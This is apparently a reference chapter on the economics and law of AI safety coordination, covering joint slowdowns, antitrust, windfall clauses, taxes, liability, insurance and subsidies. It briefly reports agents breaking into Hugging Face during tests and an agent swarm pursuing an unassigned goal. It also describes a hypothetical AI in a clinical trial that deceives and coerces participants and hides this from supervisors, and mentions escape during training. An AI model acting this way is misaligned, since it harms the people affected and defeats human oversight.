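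## Can rival companies slow down together without a government?

By September 2026, the heads of the leading American developers were saying publicly that the whole industry should slow down. Whether they can do this without a government depends on whether each company gains more by keeping to a joint slowdown than by abandoning it.

### What makes restraint worth keeping

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate, which here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, when they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and when they lose a lot if nobody does. It is also more likely when a developer that cooperates alone is not badly hurt, and when one that stops cooperating while the others continue gains little. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything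 else.

The testing game from the start of this reference shows how much each condition matters. Two companies got $40 million each if both ran the safety tests and $37 million each if both skipped them. A company that skipped alone got $66 million and left its rival with $11 million. If they play once, each company earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does. But companies release new models repeatedly, so each can respond to what its rival did last time. Suppose each company tests until its rival skips, then skips for good. Compared with continued testing, a company that skips first gains $26 million in that round and loses $3 million in every later one. Both will keep testing only if each values money earned in the next round at least 90% as much as money earned in the current one.

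The table changes one condition at a time. The last column shows how likely a company must think its rival is to cooperate before it will risk cooperating itself. These figures assume that the company values the next round at 95% of the current one and that an uncooperative rival always skips.

| Change to the game | Lowest value of the next round | Lowest trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 90% | 46% |
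| **Larger shared gains (both get 45 if both test)** | 72% | 17% |
| **Less exposure (testing alone pays 30, not 11)** | 90% | 18% |
| **Less advantage (skipping alone pays 50, not 66)** | 77% | 36% |
| **Larger shared losses (both get 30 if both skip)** | 72% | 10% |

Small changes in the shared gains and losses have large effects because they recur in every round. Reducing a company's exposure to a rival that doesn't cooperate doesn't help two companies that already trust each other, but it makes a first attempt at cooperation much less risky.

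Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to improve these conditions: correct misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on research and engineering, open more of the work to oversight, and reward companies for keeping to standards. They warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round. Suppose the example also had a 15% chance after each round that one company pulls permanently ahead and the game ends. The value of the next round would then fall from 95% to 81%, and the companies would stop testing.

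### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* replaces the separate rounds with a race in which two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

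There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, which can grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. After a pause above the threshold, existing systems stay risky until safety catches up with them.

Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and the threshold rises at half the maximum speed. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep level with the threshold.

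Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises, pausing if they are a little above it. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a bit further, but it then gives up its lead by holding back until its rival draws level.

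Which strategy can last as an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard *h*. This is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may be rising.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ***h* < (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| **Between the two limits** | 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
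| ***h* > (1 − *g*)α** | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

The lower limit on the hazard is the growth the firms give up by pacing together, 10% minus 5%. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing. The upper limit is half of a leader's 30% growth, the amount it gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. Above that limit, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

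In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing together to racing. With a constant hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing together is worth ten years of current profit and racing 6.7. Yet if each firm expects the other to race, both will. A leader that slows down while its rival races gets a short safe period and loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down is worth 1.5% less to the leader than racing from the start.

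These firms need confidence in each other more than they need legal enforcement. In Gan's model, where companies choose their speed only once, an unenforced pledge to slow down fails. Here, a firm can watch its rival and return to racing if the rival cheats. A public promise could therefore move both firms from racing to pacing without anyone enforcing it. When the hazard is low, the same promise would not help.

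Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying level with the threshold. If the threshold rose at 80% of the maximum speed instead of half, the two limits would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Waiting too long makes pacing harder. At a hazard of 10%, tied firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose years of growth during a pause and still be exposed to the danger.

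The model has only two firms, and both know where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about that, and a company that wants to race can always persuade itself that the threshold is higher than its rivals think. The firms in the model also count only their own losses, so they would not slow down for a hazard of 4% a year, though the public would find it intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider harm.

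### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and starts to earn profits or create risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead its rival can no longer erase, because once the rival finds out, it cannot go faster than full speed.

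In the example, if the hazard is 10% a year, the firms can keep pacing together even when they see each other's progress almost six years late. At 6% the longest workable delay is one year, and at 5.5% it is six months. Below 5% the firms will not pace together however quickly they see each other's progress, and above 15% they can do so whatever the delay. Transparency therefore matters most when the hazard is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

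Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would make pacing possible in more cases but could not guarantee it, since joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the delay. The assumption that a model creates no risk before release also understates the danger of secrecy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during OpenAI's own tests.

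### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The industry had been moving towards a joint slowdown for several months. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That month, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each proposed a body that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. All three wanted the United States to set the body's terms.

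In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to study how today's models go wrong.

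His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

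*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk responded "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed 90 minutes later, and Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to bring in evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which listed competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. China was another obstacle, since Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers without being overtaken.

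David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election ploy. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a leader can risk slowing down first if it expects its rival to follow, so the dare was reasonable.

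Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, such an assurance would not help, since each side would still do better by racing. If the companies lack only this assurance, they are in the middle region, and outside evaluators could make a large difference. If they would race even with it, they give up little by saying they are willing to slow down.

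By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's second essay says the White House Accord, signed on September 29, encouraged similar steps across the industry. The essay also outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. OpenAI followed on November 30 with its own proposal for shared standards. The companies had made some progress on checking each other's conduct, but a common speed limit was still a proposal, and Amodei was looking to legislation to provide it.

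### When slowing down together is illegal

Competition law is one reason to turn to legislation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements between rivals to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

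In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the legal risk of an agreement to pause depends on its design. He builds on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to control the danger.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
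| --- | --- |
| **Each company decides for itself whether to pause** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses** | Medium, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| **The companies sign a joint agreement to pause** | High, because a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| **A law requires every company to pause** | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

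A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold. They would also help prove an antitrust conspiracy, because they show that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and might advise against even a legal pause.

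The first lawsuit came on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on the executives' own statements and on press reports, and it does not allege that their fears are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google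 made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who might get improvements later than they otherwise would.

Public support for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. The weeks of joint work could matter more, depending on whether the companies discussed safety methods or promised each other that they would slow down.

Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a planned collaboration in advance. ProMarket recommends this for the companies working together on cyber defence after the announcement of Claude Mythos, to keep their coalition from becoming a cartel. A proposal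 in Lawfare would go further, with safe harbours for responsible cooperation and official guidance that antitrust agencies will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or whether existing principles are enough.

Felstead prefers a narrow mechanism to a general exemption, and considers a legal duty to stop at specified danger levels the cleanest solution. Companies need little from the government beyond clearer guidance to share safety research and use outside evaluators, but they probably need its active approval to set a binding joint limit on development speed, at least in the United States.

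### Promises that make losing less costly

Companies can also reduce their incentive to race without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. One way is the windfall clause, a pledge to give much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly, and Bova and colleagues worked out how much it could improve safety.

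In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the clause multiplies the enmity between the companies by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*),

where τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates and *d* is the fraction of its value that a company feels it loses when the money goes to good causes. In the earlier example, the winner donated five sixths of the prize and *d* was 0.4. The clause therefore cut the enmity from 0.8 to 0.2, which equalled the leader's lead, so the leader could afford full safety.

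A company gains from such a clause if the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it gives away. Without the clause, the leader in the example has only a 25% chance of a safe win, so it gains from a suitable clause if it values a donated dollar at more than 20% of a dollar it keeps. If the race were less dangerous and the leader's safety level were already 80%, that threshold would be about 44%.

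Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company risks giving away its winnings while its rivals keep theirs. They also find that companies that sign before they know who is ahead rarely want to leave once they find out. This makes the promise more believable during the race, but a winner could still break it afterwards.

A windfall clause also leaves the hazard externality in place. In Gan's main scenario, removing only the contest would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while a common speed limit would lower it to 6%. In that model, a clause that every company trusted could therefore achieve most of the risk reduction of a speed limit without anyone having to measure speed.

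OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, both companies gained when the follower dropped out, so OpenAI's promise would benefit both if it were the follower and kept its word. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success. It is least likely to decide that a rival it distrusts qualifies, which is when the race is most dangerous. The charter also gives little guidance when several companies are almost level, since each can believe the others should help it. And an agreement to stop competing with a rival could raise the same antitrust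 questions as a joint pause.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many critics think the leading companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The Trump administration called the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and freedom from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that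 cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself.

These critics have a point even if every executive is sincere. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developing AI costs nothing and that a firm's own progress helps it more than its rival's progress hurts it, so their firms have no reason to slow down together unless there is a danger. Real developers spend heavily on computing power, and a joint slowdown would save some of that money even if AI were perfectly safe. Firms would also have a reason to slow down without any danger if the two rates in the example were reversed, so that progress raised a firm's own profit by 20% a year and cut its rival's by 30%. Racing would then shrink both firms' profits by 10% a year, so they would gain from slowing down together, just as a cartel gains from limiting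 its output. An antitrust authority would struggle to tell these firms from firms that feared a disaster.

The form of the limit provides some evidence. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, only firms at the frontier hold back, and the others may race until they catch up. If the leader was six months of full-speed work ahead and then moved at half speed, its rival would catch up within a year. A rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would stop the others from catching up and make it harder for newcomers to compete. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would not require frontier developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". If he meant that Anthropic should keep its lead, his rivals would have good reason to prefer a limit that applies only at the frontier.

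## Would taxes, liability or insurance make developers bear the risk?

A joint slowdown depends on companies trusting each other, and in the United States it may also break antitrust law. A government could instead let each company choose its own speed but charge it for the harm it is likely to do to others. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing an AI system that has a 10% chance of doing $1.5 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $150 million, so if the developer's earnings equal the system's whole benefit, society would lose $50 million on average from the release. Faced with a tax of $150 million, the developer would hold the system back. If $20 million of safeguards would cut the chance of damage to 2%, the tax would fall to $30 million. The developer would then buy the safeguards, release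 the system and keep $50 million, which is also society's expected gain. The government could leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, but it would have to know how well they worked to set the tax.

Companies would still compete with each other under the tax. In Gan's main scenario, developers that counted each other's losses as their own would still run a 33% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% under racing and 6% under a common speed limit. A tax that also covered the public's losses should lower the risk further.

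### Why optimism defeats the tax

A government can charge for expected damage in advance or tax the developer after the damage happens. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that both methods work if the developer and the public agree about the risk, but collecting afterwards fails if the developer is more optimistic. In the example, a developer that put the chance of damage at 5% would expect to pay only $75 million, so it would release the system. The unilateralist's curse suggests that the developers who go ahead will often be the optimistic ones.

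Charging in advance solves this problem for a full release, because the developer owes $150 million whatever it believes, but it doesn't solve the problem for trials. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can first give its system to a limited number of users, learn something about the harm and then decide whether to release it to everyone. Optimistic developers expect good news from the trial, so they value it more and want a larger one than is best for the public, which bears any harm during the trial.

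Suppose a trial with 100,000 users would certainly reveal the harm, and one with 25,000 would have a 50% chance of revealing it. If 10,000 users would be best for society, a developer that expects twice as much benefit from the results would choose 40,000. The regulator could correct this by taxing optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe what developers believe, and the optimists would pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax. A single tax rate leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

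Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two regulatory decisions instead of a tax. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release; otherwise, it sets a maximum number of users for a trial. After the trial, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the public and so wants a trial at least as large as the limit. The scheme also works when a company could not pay for the damage. Britain's financial regulator introduced similar trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done the same.

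Guerreiro and colleagues' case against taxes applies only to taxes that charge the same amount for each user. They accept that a tax could match their scheme by confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit on users, which would in effect ban exceeding it. Their scheme also requires the regulator to estimate the harm correctly. Their model has only one developer, so it does not include a race. It also treats the harm as ending when the system is withdrawn, but a limit on users would do little about an AI system that escaped during training.

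### Slower adoption when harm may be permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harm that withdrawing a technology may not undo. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their numerical example, the chance that it does is 20%. If the technology is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is then one to five times its output.

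Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that the technology is harmful, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the potential damage exceeds the technology's benefits. When the damage is smaller, adoption should be faster if the technology grows faster.

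Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. The best tax therefore differs between sectors. As a share of a sector's output, it is

μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − *g*),

where μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then appear, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The damage that firms ignore is δ − γ, as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate and *g* is the technology's growth rate. If firms ignore damage equal to their whole output, the formula gives an initial tax of 36% of output in the slower case and 250% in the faster one. Few governments could set a tax with confidence when so much depends on a growth forecast. If separate taxes are impractical, Acemoglu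 and Lensman show that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can still be better than doing nothing.

The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research in which people learn by using AI, and this learning can justify faster adoption as long as adoption is reversible. A tax on adoption also would not cover the danger from models that a developer uses only internally.

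### How liability prices harm

Liability works like a Pigouvian tax that courts collect after the harm. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability suits AI better than a tax. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because the harm from each tonne is fairly predictable, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, the danger of each decision is hard to measure in advance, but victims can often trace the harm to a particular system.

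American law usually requires victims to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an earlier summary of Weil's proposal, explains that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that choosing not to build the system doesn't count. Weil favours strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm even if they were careful. This would give them a reason to look for new precautions, whereas a duty of reasonable care mostly rewards them for adopting established ones.

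Strict liability still cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of a disaster that costs others $10 trillion. A precaution that limited the damage to $2 trillion would save society $8 billion on average but save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no one able to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary liability does not make developers bear most of the risk.

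### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer should also pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. In his example, a system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim an extra $20 million.

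Those damages match the risk only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion, so the court would have to award $20 billion. If one in a thousand did, it would have to award $2 trillion, about twice Anthropic's valuation in June. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses of this kind.

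He also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages on how much the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another quantity.

The chance of catastrophe is hard to estimate, and if the jury put it at 2% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator can revise a mistaken rule more easily than a court can undo a verdict that has bankrupted a company.

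Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Courts also have no precedent for basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, and could make them before the first accident.

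Liability also misses some of the harm that companies do by speeding each other up. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes an accident. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for the accident. Liability might also fail to reach foreign developers, unless countries agreed to enforce each other's judgments.

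Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. To deploy a system, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. An optimistic developer would then pay a premium based on the insurer's view of the danger.

### When insurers cannot tell who is careful

Insurers face adverse selection in the strict sense because they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. In the lemons model, the buyer rather than the seller lacked information. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and each wants cover for a possible $1 billion claim.

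| Millions of dollars a year | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chance of a claim** | 1% | 5% |
| **Expected claims** | 10 | 50 |
| **Most it would pay for full cover** | 15 | 60 |
| **Premium if the insurer can see the risk** | 10 | 50 |
| **Premium if it cannot and both buy** | 30 | 30 |
| **Premium after careful developers leave** | No cover | 50 |

A careful developer will not pay $30 million for insurance worth $15 million to it, so it drops out. Only careless developers remain, and the premium rises to $50 million. Careful developers would stay only if they made up at least seven in eight developers.

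Inspections could solve the problem if they cost less than $5 million each, the gap between a careful developer's expected claims and the most it would pay for full cover. An insurer could also offer a smaller policy that covers a fifth of any claim for $2 million. If the value of cover is proportional to its size, this policy is worth $3 million to a careful developer. A careless developer would gain $10 million from it after paying the premium, no more than it gains from full cover at $50 million, so it has no reason to switch. Any larger policy at the same rate would attract careless developers too. Careful developers would therefore still bear four-fifths of any claim.

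Insurance also creates moral hazard, so an insurer has to keep checking a developer's precautions after it sells the policy.

### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers have found insurance scarce. Semafor relayed a 2025 report that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a disputed figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company's IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities.

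Insurers have been removing AI cover from the ordinary policies of businesses that use it. In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to limit claims involving AI agents and chatbots. By July 2026, more insurers were applying to use three standard exclusions, according to Carrier Management (2026). One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

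State regulators have rarely objected. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites a report that they approved more than 80% of such requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (Big “I”) puts the approval rate at just over 41%, but the refusal rate at under 1%. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

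Other companies are starting to insure AI risks. The Royal Gazette, reporting on a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, lists separate AI policies from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor all of a client's AI agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

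Adverse selection may have contributed to the retreat, but insurers have other reasons to withdraw. According to Econofact, they lack reliable data on AI losses and doubt that they could cover large ones. Many clients also depend on the same few models, so their losses could come all at once, and better inspections would not remove this problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will very rarely have more than 20, so $200 million is almost always enough. If a fault in one model would affect every client at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion available for the year when that happens.

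### Can insurers act as private regulators?

An insurer that passes a dangerous client has to pay the claims, so it has a better reason to be strict than the vehicle inspectors in Chile, who lost customers by failing cars and paid nothing for the pollution. Tomei and colleagues give two examples of insurers changing their clients' behaviour. Some cyber insurers charge more or refuse cover when a firm's security is poor, and higher premiums have led owners of commercial buildings to make improvements such as new roofs.

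However, insurers know much more about roofs than about frontier AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that insurers failed to assess complex mortgage products before the financial crisis. Their guarantees made these products more attractive to investors and helped spread the risk. The article still recommends that insurers encourage good risk management rather than exclude AI from coverage completely.

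An insurer's financial incentives also stop at the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, a $1 trillion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $300 million one. The insurer would push developers to prevent the accidents most likely to lead to a claim, such as data leaks, but would have no extra reason to prevent the worst ones. Weil's insurance requirement could raise the limits, but if nobody sold enough cover and developers could not raise the capital themselves, the requirement would amount to a ban.

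Insurance exclusions can also put pressure on developers. A business that loses its AI cover may stop using AI, which is Allen's concern, or it may ask its supplier for an indemnity. An indemnity gives the developer a reason to protect its customers but not strangers.

### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Governments can also subsidize safety work instead of charging developers for the risks they create. Subsidies suit research that every developer can use, since each has too little reason to fund it alone. A grant to a single company may add less than its full value to safety spending, because a company that planned to spend $100 million of its own money could take a $50 million grant and cut its own spending to $50 million.

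Even a large, genuine increase in safety research may not be enough. If each developer in Gan's model devoted 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, it would learn only about 62% faster, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Gan finds that the risk of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety budgets and a coordinated pace, the risk would be 4%.

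Another option is to make computing power itself cheaper or more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The odds that a company's system is safe are

*s* = *A* *X*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ), with *p* = *B* *X*ₚ^β,

where *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power it spends on safety and performance, *p* is performance, and *A* and *B* measure how productive that spending is. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ shows how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

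Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead a company to buy four times as much computing power for each use. Its system starts with a 75% chance of being safe (odds of 3 to 1). If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 4.2 to 1 and the chance to 81%. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 2.1 to 1 and the chance to 68%. For identical companies, cheaper computing power raises the risk when θ is greater than α/β, because better performance then adds more danger than the extra safety work can offset. In that case, a tax on computing power would make AI safer. If θ is less than α/β, the same tax would make AI more dangerous, as a cap on resources can when there are few rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

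A subsidy for one company can backfire too, by intensifying the race, if it is too small to put rivals out of contention. A larger one can let the company spend heavily on safety without worrying about them. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, one company turns computing power into performance twice as efficiently as its rival, and the government can halve the price of computing power for either or both. Helping only the more efficient company is best when the conflict between safety and performance is moderately strong, but helping neither is best when it is very strong.

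Subsidising the more cautious company works reliably only under narrow conditions. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a subsidy should go to a company that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only slightly, helping the more cautious company can lower overall safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Where companies differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, subsidising the less cautious one is often better. That company is then under less pressure to rush, and its cautious rival is less likely to cut its own precautions in response.

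Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by simulating many cases but did not prove them mathematically. They assumed that performance affects only who wins the prize. If a better system were worth more in itself, a company with a very large subsidy might keep pushing for performance even after its rivals had fallen behind.

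## Would mandatory standards, audits or licences work?

Taxes and liability require someone to put a price on the harm. A government can instead require every developer to take certain precautions. In the testing game from the start of this reference, neither company tests, because testing alone is so costly. A law that makes both companies test removes the disadvantage of testing alone and leaves both better off. A company could therefore sensibly lobby for the law while still skipping the tests until the law passes.

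The law works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the $26 million that a company gains when it alone skips the tests. If the regulator catches half of all offenders, the fine must exceed $52 million.

Some developers have asked for rules of this kind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Musk suggested that the main American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and, unlike an auditor who hopes for repeat business, little reason to be lenient. But they would have a reason to exaggerate any fault, and they could learn a lot from the access.

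### Rules on effort, disclosure and speed

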